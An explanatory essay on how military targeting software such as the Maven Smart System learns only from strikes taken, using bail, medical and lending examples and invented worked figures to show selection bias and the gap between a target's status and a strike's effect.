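# Selective labels and targeting systems that learn only from strikes taken

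## How targets are chosen and how a system learns from the record

Selective labels are recorded answers that exist only for cases in which someone made a particular decision, which in military targeting is the decision to strike. An armed force that bombs a building usually examines the damage afterwards and records what it found, and engineers can use these records to train or test software that recommends targets. When the force leaves a building alone, it may well record nothing about what happened there next. These gaps in the record existed before the software, but they matter more as armed forces use machines to find and rank more of their targets.

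### From suspicion to strike

The United States has published a detailed targeting procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for operations that involve more than one service. The procedure is a cycle of six phases, which can overlap. A commander sets objectives; staff develop and rank targets; planners compare the means available; the commander assigns forces; units carry out the mission; staff assess the result. The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for engagement or other action. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has a wider definition that explicitly includes people and groups and covers both lethal and non-lethal means.

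Suppose a drone crew films lorries arriving at night at a walled compound outside a town, and an analyst suspects that rockets are stored there. She nominates the compound, which means she puts it forward as a possible target. She also opens an electronic folder, with an identification number, for the intelligence, planning and legal material about it.

Next, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet the compound if he sees a high risk that the analysts have misread it, or that it serves civilians as well as fighters. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies, and the commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer. A validation board or similar body then checks the compound against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If it passes, it joins the joint target list, or a restricted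 list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

Listed targets must still be selected for each period of operations. Commanders nominate targets from the lists, staff merge the nominations into one ranking, and the overall commander approves it. The ranking may contain more targets than the force can reach, so planners draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. Specialists also pick an exact aimpoint, match a weapon to it and estimate the effects, including harm to nearby civilians. They are supposed to do this for each workable pairing of a capability with a target. Watching and waiting is not such a pairing, so this step produces no forecast of what would happen if the force waited.

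Then an aircraft drops the bomb, and staff make a battle damage assessment, the military's estimate of what the strike hit and what it did. They might report only a collapsed roof, or they might also report secondary explosions, which would suggest that there were rockets inside.

If the lorries look ready to leave, staff go through the same steps quickly, within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs accept that staff may describe such a target in less detail before they strike it, so the target's folder can contain little information.

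### The same compound, held

Suppose the commander decides on a hold, meaning no strike on the compound for now. He may doubt the analyst's reading, or want to see who visits. He may prefer to send soldiers to capture the people inside, or to jam their radios. Or the compound may have fallen below the cut line on a day when aircraft were short, which has nothing to do with what anyone thought of the evidence.

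A hold may be temporary. The Joint Chiefs' category of "unscheduled" targets includes those that staff nominated but that did not make the approved ranking, and a force can still strike them if priorities or access change. If a compound is held for three weeks and then bombed, it enters the record as a strike, and the delay appears, if at all, only in the surveillance notes in its folder.

The target's folder remains after the decision, and the Joint Chiefs want verifiable procedures for taking targets off a list, so there should be a record of the removal. But staff assess effectiveness after forces have acted against a target. If forces leave a compound alone, staff have no action to assess, and the drone that was watching it may have gone elsewhere.

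| Record | Compound struck | Compound held |
|---|---|---|
| Target folder, any vetting response, validation | Yes | As far as the case got |
| Aimpoint, weapon, estimate of civilian harm | Yes | Only if planning reached that stage |
| What followed | Battle damage assessment | A report if soldiers attempted capture or used non-lethal means; possibly nothing if the commander waited or dropped the case |
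| What the other choice would have led to | No | No |

### Outcomes that never happened

The bottom row of the table would stay empty even in a perfectly run headquarters, because it is for counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose a woman with a headache takes a tablet, and an hour later the pain has gone. She cannot observe whether it would have gone without the tablet. She could ask friends who had headaches and took nothing, but they may have taken nothing because their headaches were mild.

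The same problem arises with the compound. Rocket fire from around the town stops in the week after the strike. The bomb may have destroyed the store, or the crew may have moved the rockets out some days earlier and would have stayed quiet anyway. The effect of the strike is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it, and the assessment covers at most the first of these.

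A record that covers only strikes lacks two things. The first is what happened after each hold, when the force decided not to strike. A force that kept a camera on the compound could have recorded this. The second is what would have happened at each struck compound if the force had held off. No one can observe that, so analysts have to estimate it, usually from comparable places that the force left alone. This means they need a record of what happened after holds. Even with that record, their estimates can be biased, because commanders seldom choose holds at random and the places they leave alone may differ from the places they strike.

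### Labels, training and evaluation

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions while a person makes the decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024) that armed forces have used such tools for decades. Older ones follow fixed rules. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same answer every time and needs no past cases. Newer ones use machine learning, adjusting their internal numbers, called parameters, to fit patterns in large datasets. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the person's judgement, and they found many instances where it seemed to do the opposite.

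A learning system usually needs labels, which are the recorded answers that it is supposed to predict or that its owners use to score it. An analyst can tag a picture "lorry" whether or not anyone later bombs the lorry, but an entry such as "munitions present, secondary explosions seen" exists only because someone dropped a bomb.

In an invented example, a force has struck 300 of 1,000 past nominations and held the other 700. Its engineers use battle damage assessments as labels, so they have 300 labelled cases. They train the program on 240 of these. For each case, the program computes an answer from what the folder contained before the strike, compares that answer with the label, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The engineers keep the other 60 cases for evaluation. They run the trained program on these with the labels hidden and count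 how often it is right.

If the program gets 54 of the 60 test cases right, its score of 90 percent applies only to the sort of targets that commanders chose to strike. The 700 cases in which commanders held fire played no part in training or evaluation, so the score would be the same however well or badly the program did on them. Even with a perfect score, the program would predict only what an assessment would report if the force struck a given compound. A commander who is considering holding fire also wants to know what would happen after a hold, and none of the 300 labels records that.

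A targeting program can also be evaluated on strike results without being trained on them. It might learn entirely from tagged photographs, while its owners judge it by how its recommended strikes turned out. The missing results from strikes not taken would then leave its training unharmed but still fully affect its evaluation. The same is true of a rule-based program that doesn't learn from data at all. Assessing the effect of the missing results therefore requires asking whether a military uses strikes to evaluate its program, as well as whether it "trains on strikes".

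### Maven in late 2026

The best documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 and which also produces image-recognition models trained partly on drone footage. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

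Maven combines drone and satellite video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts used to gather from separate terminals. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites the journalist Katrina Manson. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The user selects a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could hit it. The user can compare these assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result through the same sensors.

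That ranking compares ways of striking. Language models inside Maven can suggest courses of action more broadly, but CSIS gives no example of a suggestion to wait.

Most of the chain that began with our analyst's folder can now run through one piece of software, Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that it was in every combatant command by March. It is less certain how deeply the commands rely on it. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the department had disclosed little about its progress beyond fragmented deployments.

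*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports what two officials said about Maven's scale at a conference in September. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January. Cameron Stanley, the AI chief, credited Maven with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That is roughly 340 a day, which fits the 300 to 500 a day that Newsmax, citing CSIS, gives for the campaign after its third week. More than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours. "Helping" is vague, and Stanley did not specify how many of the 13,000 Maven had flagged first.

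Other figures describe the software's capacity. Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), estimates that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. Tom's Hardware reports second-hand that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that then oversaw Maven's image-recognition work, claimed a rate of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

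These statements omit the most useful figure, the number of nominations that commanders turned down. If Maven had processed 5,000 targets a day while forces struck 340, more than nine in ten would have ended the day as holds. This is only an illustration, because the accounts don't define "process" and one compound may come up many times. For Maven's earlier use in Iraq and Syria, the US military keeps secret even the number of strikes that the algorithms aided (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*).

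Speed also affects what people write down. CSIS says Maven can make decisions faster without any loss of rigour, and cites exercises in which about 20 soldiers matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Those exercises are evidence about output per person, not the quality of each decision. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little insight into why the software had flagged them. One man's habits prove nothing about 100,000 users, but his case shows how little a record can contain. A click on "accept" records only that somebody agreed, and a click to reject could likewise leave out the reason and what the place turned out to be.

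A campaign at this pace adds thousands of strikes to the files within weeks, each with a time, a location and possibly a later damage assessment. The targets that commanders passed over in those weeks are not assessed unless someone arranges it. If the record that reaches the engineers holds only strikes, it is unclear what a system can learn from it about when not to strike.

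## The selective labels problem

Researchers have mostly studied records of this kind in American bail courts, where a judge's decision determines whether anyone can find out if the judge was right. Bail decisions are very different from air strikes, but the gap in the record is similar, and the courts have supplied hundreds of thousands of cases to study.

### The bail case

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York City between 2008 and 2013, judges were supposed under state law to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. A program could help by estimating this risk from past cases, and the natural label would be whether each defendant returned to court. But defendants in jail can't skip court, so the label exists only for those whom a judge released.

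*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and four co-authors, defines selectively labelled data as data in which people's earlier choices determined which outcomes anyone could observe. The cases with observed outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all cases.

The same team, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, analysed the New York data at length in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), using 554,689 cases to train and test their program. Judges released 73.6 percent of these defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear. The remaining 26.4 percent of defendants, about 146,000 people, stayed in jail, so no one knows how many of them would have returned to court. The program could still calculate a risk for each of them from their criminal record and current charge, but there was no outcome to check it against.

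Whether a defendant goes home can depend on money as well as the judge's opinion of the risk. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes, a judge may set bail, which the defendant then either pays or doesn't. Some defendants are therefore missing from the labels because they were poor. Similarly, a compound may go unbombed because no aircraft was free. How much a missing label harms a learning system depends heavily on whether judgement or shortage caused it.

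*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives another example, from child welfare. Staff screen reports about children, and some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are recorded only for the reports they pass on for investigation. The paper distinguishes such cases from tasks in which people assign labels by annotation, because there the decision does not affect the label. The selective labels problem therefore does not arise when an analyst tags a photograph of a lorry.

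### The wanted probability and the learned one

A little notation makes the error easier to see. Let Y be the answer that the system's owners want to predict, written as 1 or 0. In the bail case Y = 1 if the defendant would fail to appear when released. For a nominated person, let Y = 1 if he is a fighter and Y = 0 if he is a civilian. (Whether a strike would achieve more than some other action is a separate question, which this Y leaves out.)

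X stands for everything about the case in the data that the program receives, such as a defendant's age and past offences, or a nominated person's location and phone contacts. D is the human decision. D = 1 is the choice that reveals the label, which means release for a judge and a strike for a commander. D = 0 is jail or a hold. P means probability, and the upright bar means "among cases with". The owners want to know

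P(Y=1 | X),

which is the share of fighters among all nominations with a given set of recorded facts. A program that trains only on cases with labels learns

P(Y=1 | X, D=1),

which is the share of fighters among nominations that had those recorded facts and that someone also decided to strike. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, put the difference in words. The owners think they are asking whether something is likely, given the data. The program answers whether it is likely given the data and given that a human already expected it.

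### A thousand nominations

In an invented example, an armed force has 1,000 nominated targets who look alike in its data. They live in the same district, drive the same kind of vehicle and have similar phone records, so X is the same for all of them. Before each decision, analysts watch live video of the person, but nobody adds what they see to the data. Based on the video, the force strikes 400 people and does not strike the other 600.

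Suppose we could learn the truth about all 1,000.

| Decision | Fighters | Civilians | Total | Share of fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 360 | 40 | 400 | 90% |
| Hold | 180 | 420 | 600 | 30% |
| All nominations | 540 | 460 | 1,000 | 54% |

The engineers train a program on the first row, the only one they have. The program can't distinguish between the nominations, so it gives each one a 90 percent probability of being a fighter. The true share across the whole list is 54 percent, so the program predicts 100 civilians where there are 460.

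The usual test, which checks the program against strikes the engineers held back, would not reveal this. About 90 percent of the people in those strikes will also have been fighters, so the program will look perfectly accurate. More data would not help either. With 40,000 strikes that analysts chose in the same way, the program's estimate would only settle more firmly on 90 percent. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) identifies the core problem as evaluating a new system with data from the decision system that people hope to improve.

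The 90 percent figure is correct for people whom analysts have watched on video and decided to strike, but it is far too high for people who have just been added to the list. A commander who reads it before anyone has looked at the video will think that one in ten nominated people is a civilian, when nearly half are.

Engineers might fill in the missing labels by assumption. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a similar practice in medical research, where researchers count untested patients as healthy. The equivalent here would be to record all 600 held people as civilians, on the assumption that the analysts had some reason not to strike them. The program would then learn from 360 fighters in 1,000 cases and produce an estimate of 36 percent, which is too low. So if a supplier says that its program trained on every nomination and not only on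 strikes, the buyer still needs to ask how the supplier labeled the holds.

### Information that nobody recorded

The size of the error follows from the table. The overall share of fighters is an average of the share among strikes and the share among holds, weighted by how common each decision is:

P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0).

In numbers, 0.4 × 90 percent plus 0.6 × 30 percent makes 54 percent. Subtracting both sides from the learned probability, and using the fact that the two weights add up to one, gives the error:

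P(Y=1 | X, D=1) − P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=0 | X) × [P(Y=1 | X, D=1) − P(Y=1 | X, D=0)].

The error is 0.6 × (90 − 30), or 36 percentage points. It disappears if the force holds nobody, or if the people it strikes and the people it holds contain the same share of fighters. Statisticians call the second condition independence of Y and D given X. Once you know the recorded facts, also knowing that the analysts chose to strike does not help you predict whether the person was a fighter.

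Bad weather could leave labels missing without biasing the rate the program learns. Suppose the analysts had no video and struck 400 of the 1,000 because fog covered the others, and fog was equally likely to cover fighters and civilians. About 216 of the 400 would have been fighters. The program would learn a rate of 54 percent, which is correct for the whole list even though 600 labels were missing.

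The video breaks the condition because it influenced the decision and was related to the truth, but was not recorded in the data. Doctors also have unrecorded information, such as how much pain a patient is in and how sick she looks (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024, *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*). Of two patients with identical files, the one the doctor sends for a test is therefore more likely to be ill.

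Balachandar and colleagues also show how this can distort a learned pattern. They used data on 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram in the following ten years. Britain invites women for routine breast screening only from the age of 50, so earlier mammograms are unusual, and the women who have them tend to be at much higher risk than others their age. When the researchers fitted their model without an outside figure for how common the disease is overall, it learned that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls. Earlier research contradicts the fall. When they added the figure, the model learned a more plausible trend.

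A bail program would usually underestimate danger, whereas a targeting program overestimates it, because a judge's labels come from the people who seemed least dangerous and a commander's come from those who seemed most dangerous. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine that judges can see gang tattoos on some young defendants, that the tattoos predict crime well, and that judges never release anyone who has one. If the data don't record tattoos, a program would assess every young defendant by the record of those without them, which would make releasing young defendants look safer than it is.

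The better the analysts are at identifying fighters, the more misleading the record becomes. If they had been guessing, the strikes would have been a fair sample and the program would have learned 54 percent. With perfect analysts, all 400 people struck would have been fighters, and the program would have learned 100 percent.

How much the unrecorded information matters is therefore an open question in any given setting. In New York it seems to have mattered little. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into five groups by leniency. Which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day, so the groups saw similar defendants. The team trained a program only on defendants released by the most lenient group, then used it to predict how defendants released by the stricter groups would behave. The predictions matched the outcomes closely. If the stricter judges had used information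 missing from the files to pick out lower-risk defendants, the people they released should have behaved better than predicted.

The team also built a program that imitated the judges using only the files. They estimated that releasing defendants in the order this program suggested would have produced much better results than the judges achieved. Whatever the judges were reacting to beyond the files, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, apparently made their decisions worse.

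These findings are about bail judges, and there is no reason to assume that they hold for targeting. Live video of a compound could show an analyst much that the file omits. But the artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept" on whatever Maven offered him was probably not adding much information of his own. The comparison of judges also could not cover every defendant, because even the most lenient group jailed 17.1 percent of defendants, and a defendant whom every judge would jail never gets a label.

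### Cases that nobody ever acts on

Suppose the force in the example now records what its analysts see. They tag each video "weapon visible" or "no weapon visible", and the tag becomes part of X. Suppose also that they based their decisions only on whether a weapon was visible, so they struck all 400 people with a visible weapon and held fire on all 600 without one.

There is no longer any unrecorded information. The program's 90 percent is now correct for people with a visible weapon. But P(Y=1 | X, D=1) is undefined for people without one, because it is an average over strikes on such people and there were none. The program will still produce a number for them, because its formula accepts any input. The tag is always "weapon visible" in its training data, so the program cannot learn what difference the tag makes and may well give them 90 percent too.

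A model can learn about a group only if people with that group's recorded characteristics have some chance of receiving a label, or P(D=1 | X) > 0. Statisticians call this condition positivity or overlap. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to turn down never receive labels. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A program trained on released defendants would have to predict their outcomes from those of people arrested for other offenses.

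De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this effect in 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with more than 800 facts about each. The label was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, which the researchers could see only if hotline staff had passed the referral on for investigation. They trained one program to predict placements and another to predict whether staff would pass a referral on, then compared the two on referrals that staff would almost certainly turn away.

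On the real data the programs mostly agreed. The placement program gave fairly low risks to the few calls that staff were nearly certain to reject. The researchers then altered the data to simulate staff who rejected many more calls and were always right. The placement program failed to learn that the rejected calls were low-risk, and the failure showed up only when the researchers included rejected calls in the test. The experiment shows that this failure can happen and that an ordinary test will miss it, but not that it is common, since it was slight in the unaltered records.

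Having a few labels is only slightly better than having none. Chang and Wiens point out that doctors often decide by a threshold, for example by ordering a test only when a patient has certain symptoms, and that such rules leave gaps in the training data. If a force has struck only two of 1,000 similar people, an estimate for the whole group rests on those two, and one misidentification would move it from 100 percent to 50 percent.

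In targeting, labels are likely to be missing where a mistake would be worst. Commanders are presumably firmest in rejecting the nominations that look most like families, clinics or schools. A force can handle some of these with a fixed rule, such as the no-strike zones on Maven's screens, so the software doesn't need to learn them. It is harder to write a rule for everything that an experienced analyst refuses without thinking. If she always refuses a house when she sees children's clothes on the washing line, the software will have no example of what such a house turned out to be, even if it records washing lines.

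Meeting one of the two conditions can make the other harder to meet, as the weapon tag shows. Adding the analysts' reasons to the data makes independence more believable, but as the data explain more of the decisions, there are fewer comparable cases in which someone decided otherwise. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on both conditions for its exact answers, and offers only partial ones where the decision-maker may have seen more than the data contain. Other methods can recover some of what is missing, including contraction, which uses differences between strict and lenient decision-makers.

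### Similar problems in other fields

The best-known story about gaps in data comes from the Second World War, when the statistician Abraham Wald, of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote a series of memoranda on how to work out which parts of an aircraft were most vulnerable. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). Wald had damage reports only from aircraft that came back, a problem known as survivorship bias. Aircraft that crashed after a hit to the engine were missing from the reports, so engines could look safer than they were.

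Much of what people say about Wald has little support. The American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* counts only the memoranda and two short passages in a colleague's memoir as evidence of this work. That is a reason to doubt Outlook India's claim that the Royal Air Force added armour on his advice and its losses fell. His method did later get used to analyse data from the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

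The bomber record and the strike record have different gaps. An air force knows the fate of every aircraft it sends out, because it can count the ones that return, but it lacks a description of the lost ones, above all where they were hit. In the notation above, Y is complete and X has gaps. The reverse is true for nominated targets. According to Outlook India, Wald also assumed that enemy gunners could not aim at particular parts of an aircraft, which gave him an idea of how the hits should have fallen. Analysts hold fire on particular people for particular reasons, so no one can assume that the 600 holds were random.

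Verification bias, a problem in medical testing, is closer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and that a new blood test is positive for 80 of them and for 90 of the healthy patients. Doctors need biopsies to find out how accurate the test is, but biopsies are unpleasant, so they perform them on all 170 patients with a positive result and on only a random tenth of the 830 with a negative result. The biopsies find 82 tumours, 80 of them in patients who had tested positive. The blood test therefore seems to catch 98 percent of tumours, when it catches 80 percent.

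Here the labels are missing because of the test that the doctors want to evaluate. The error is easier to correct because the result of every blood test is on file. A statistician who knows that one negative patient in ten had a biopsy can count each tumour found in those biopsies ten times, which gives 20 missed tumours and the correct 80 percent. The 1,000 nominations can't be corrected this way, because the video used to decide whom to strike is not on file. But if a force strikes whatever its software scores most highly and then tests the software on those strikes, the test has the same verification bias as the medical one. It includes few fighters with low scores, so the software's recall, the share of real targets that it identifies, looks too high.

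*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) describes the same problem in lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If the bank rejects applicants only because their scores are below a cutoff, no unrecorded information affects its decisions. But it also has no borrowers below the cutoff to learn from, just as the force that struck only people with a visible weapon had no strikes on people without one.

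Because the baker never had the loan, there is no repayment outcome to discover, only a guess about what she would have done. A person whom analysts decide not to strike is a fighter or a civilian whatever they decide, and someone might later find out which. The bank still has a large advantage, because it can lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants below the cutoff and see who repays, with some bad debt as the worst result. An armed force that tried the same experiment would be killing people whom its own analysts had taken for civilians, so it has to find another way to learn who they were.

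## Who the target was and what the strike achieved

After a force bombs a house, its commanders want to know whether the man inside was a fighter and whether killing him did any good. These questions need different evidence, and a force can answer one perfectly while knowing almost nothing about the other. People often treat them as one question, for instance when they call a strike a success because the man it killed was a fighter.

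A target's status is what it was, such as a fighter or a civilian, a rocket store or a barn, regardless of what anyone then did about it. The effect of a strike is the difference between what followed it and what would have followed some other action. The invented list of 1,000 nominations dealt only with status.

### Status

The decision to strike or hold affects only whether anyone finds out a person's status. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write this as

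Y = D × Y*,

where Y* is the truth about a case, D is again 1 for the decision that reveals it, and Y is now only what reaches the data. One of their examples is a patient who may have had a heart attack. She has had one or she hasn't, but the hospital can record it only if a doctor orders a test. If we replace the test with a strike, the same formula describes a nominated person's status.

Rambachan and his co-authors also use the formula for bail, where Y* is what a defendant would do if a judge released him. So the same symbol can stand for a fact about someone today or for what he would do after a particular decision, which makes it easy to confuse status with effect.

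Targeting is better served by a wider use of the term "selective labels" than the one in *Ground(less) Truth*, which distinguishes labels that a decision can affect from labels that it can't. Under that distinction, a person's status would fall outside the selective labels problem because a strike doesn't change it. But the paper's examples of labels that no decision affects are things like the nutritional content of food, which a researcher can look up at any time, while the force may learn a nominated person's status only by striking.

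Even if no strike is taken, a neighbour might later identify the man, or his name might appear on a captured payroll. The label needs a date, because someone who was a farmer in March may have joined a militia by May.

### Effect

A commander who is considering a fighter and his cell, the small group he works with, can do more than strike or not strike. He can wait. He can send soldiers to capture the man, or he can use non-lethal means, such as jamming the cell's radios. From here on, let Y be 1 if the cell makes no attack in the next 90 days and 0 if it makes one. Each case then has four outcomes, one for each action:

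Y(strike), Y(wait), Y(capture), Y(non-lethal).

Statisticians use the term "potential outcomes" for the results that each possible action would produce. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes that the decision-makers determine which of these anyone observes. With four actions and two possible results for each, a cell can have any of 16 patterns of outcomes. If the force strikes and the cell stays quiet, that rules out only eight of them.

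The effect of a strike depends on the alternative it is compared with. The effect of striking instead of waiting is Y(strike) − Y(wait), and the effect of striking instead of capturing is Y(strike) − Y(capture). If a cell would attack if left alone but would go quiet after a strike or a capture, striking it achieved a lot compared with waiting, but no more than capturing it would have.

If the force waits, the man may attack, surrender, move away, be caught at a checkpoint a month later, or prove to be a civilian. Capture puts soldiers at risk but gives them a chance to question him. Jamming leaves him at large but unable to use his radio. If analysts group all three under "no strike", their figure will depend on how often the force used each. Suppose 80 percent of cells stay quiet after an attempted capture and 60 percent after waiting. A force that waited half the time and attempted capture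 the other half would record 70 percent for "no strike". A force that attempted capture one time in ten and otherwise waited would record 62 percent, though each action worked as well as it did for the first force. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* warns that predictions that pool past interventions like this fail when the mix changes.

The same paper uses two examples to show when a prediction is enough to make a decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain and everyone knows what an umbrella does. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug has to know what it will do for this patient. A force that relies on software to find fighters, and asks nothing further, treats a strike like the umbrella, because it assumes it can tell what killing a man will achieve from knowing who he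 is.

That assumption can fail even when the predictions are good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by their risk of staying on benefits for a long time, and required those with high scores to attend employment services. Researchers found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. The same problem applies to targeting, since the fighter most likely to attack may also be the easiest to replace.

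### Why bail is simpler

A defendant in jail can't miss his court date, so a judge who is choosing between jail and release and cares only about attendance has to predict only what happens after release. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, consider a choice among release, supervision (by electronic tag, for example) and detention. They assume for simplicity that detention prevents crime, which leaves the outcomes of release and supervision unknown.

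The bail record also covers the more useful of the two possible decisions. According to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), most risk assessments have a natural baseline, often the decision not to intervene, and the risk that matters is the risk under that baseline. Bail labels come from the baseline decision, which is release, whereas targeting labels come from strikes even though the baseline is waiting.

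In bail cases, whether the outcome is known depends on whether the defendant was actually detained, whatever the judge ordered. In the data behind *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges set bail for 31 percent of defendants. Of these, 45 percent eventually got out and 9 percent failed to appear. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) reports that defendants who can't pay make up about a third of Americans in pretrial detention. It treats their outcomes as unknown, though it acknowledges that one could argue the judge had granted them bail.

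The outcome of a lethal strike has to be measured among people who are still alive, such as the rest of the target's cell or the district around it. If engineers defined the outcome as later attacks by the person killed, every lethal strike would count as a complete success, including every strike on a civilian, because the dead cannot attack. Nobody knows in advance how a strike will affect the living, because the target's death may scatter the cell or bring it recruits.

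### A hundred strikes on fighters

Suppose a force kills 100 men, each from a different cell, and later confirms that all 100 were fighters. Its precision, the share of struck targets it identified correctly, is 100 percent. Over the next 90 days, 70 of the 100 cells carry out no attacks. Headquarters might call this a 70 percent success rate.

If 65 of the cells would have stayed quiet anyway, the strikes account for only five of the 70 that did. If 75 would have stayed quiet, the strikes led to attacks by five more cells than if the force had waited. Even with a flawless record of each target's status and a full record of what followed each strike, the force can't tell which of these is true.

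Some models assign the missing outcomes a value by convention. The lending model in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* gives every rejected application a reward of zero. If a force scored its holds the same way, it would compare 70 quiet cells after strikes with none after holds, and credit the strikes with all 70.

Even if the force learned that the right number is 65, it still wouldn't know what the strikes did to any particular cell. Koch and Imai sort patients into four groups: those who would survive with or without a treatment, those who would die either way, those the treatment would save, and those it would kill. Cells can be sorted the same way, and very different mixes of the four groups can produce the same totals.

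| What the cell would do | Strikes change little | Strikes change a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet either way | 65 | 35 |
| Stay quiet only after a strike | 5 | 35 |
| Stay quiet only if left alone | 0 | 30 |
| Attack either way | 30 | 0 |
| *Total quiet after a strike* | 70 | 70 |
| *Total quiet after waiting* | 65 | 65 |

In the middle column, the strikes pacified 5 cells and provoked none. In the right-hand column, they pacified 35 and provoked 30, so a force that could tell the two kinds of cell apart would gain a great deal. The force can't tell from the totals alone which column is correct, because no cell is both struck and spared.

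Koch and Imai work out which ways of scoring decisions avoid this difficulty. They show that even with comparable cases for every action, analysts can estimate an average score only if it is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. A count of needless strikes, meaning strikes on cells that would have stayed quiet anyway, meets this condition because it depends only on Y(wait). It comes to 65 in both columns. Analysts can't estimate a count of provoked attacks, because it requires both Y(strike) and Y(wait) for the same cell. That count could be anything from 0 to 30.

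These are all averages, and they don't measure how well an individual commander decided. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on luck. A commander who held fire on thin evidence may have decided well even if the cell attacked the next morning.

### Where the effect enters a decision about status

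A commander who is unsure whether a man is a fighter can't settle that first and consider the effects of a strike later, and a formula from medicine shows why. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) studies the choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, such as regular mammograms or a preventive mastectomy. In some settings, aggressive treatment always prevents the disease, much as jail prevents a missed court date. In others, treatment doesn't affect whether the patient has the disease, only how well she does if she has it. A strike on a suspected fighter is like the second case because it doesn't affect whether he is a fighter.

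In that setting, Manski shows, aggressive treatment is better when the probability of disease is above

P* = a / (a + b),

where a is what the treatment costs a healthy patient and b is what it gains for a sick one. In targeting, a is the harm of striking a civilian instead of waiting, and b is the gain from striking a real fighter instead of waiting. If the force considers the harm nine times as large as the gain, it needs to be 90 percent sure. If striking real fighters turns out to achieve only a third as much as the force believed, it needs to be about 96 percent sure. If it achieves nothing, or makes matters worse, no degree of certainty is enough.

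So b is the effect, and even a program that identifies fighters perfectly doesn't provide it. The formula can't replace the law of war, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the expected gain. But it shows that any fixed cutoff, such as "strike above 90 percent", relies on a guess about effects, even if nobody wrote it down.

### Hard cases

Suppose the force decides on 1 March to keep watching a compound. On 4 March the cell inside fires rockets at a town. On 8 March the force bombs the compound, and the cell then stays quiet for 90 days. The strike record would contain one successful strike, but not the 1 March decision to wait or the rocket fire that followed it.

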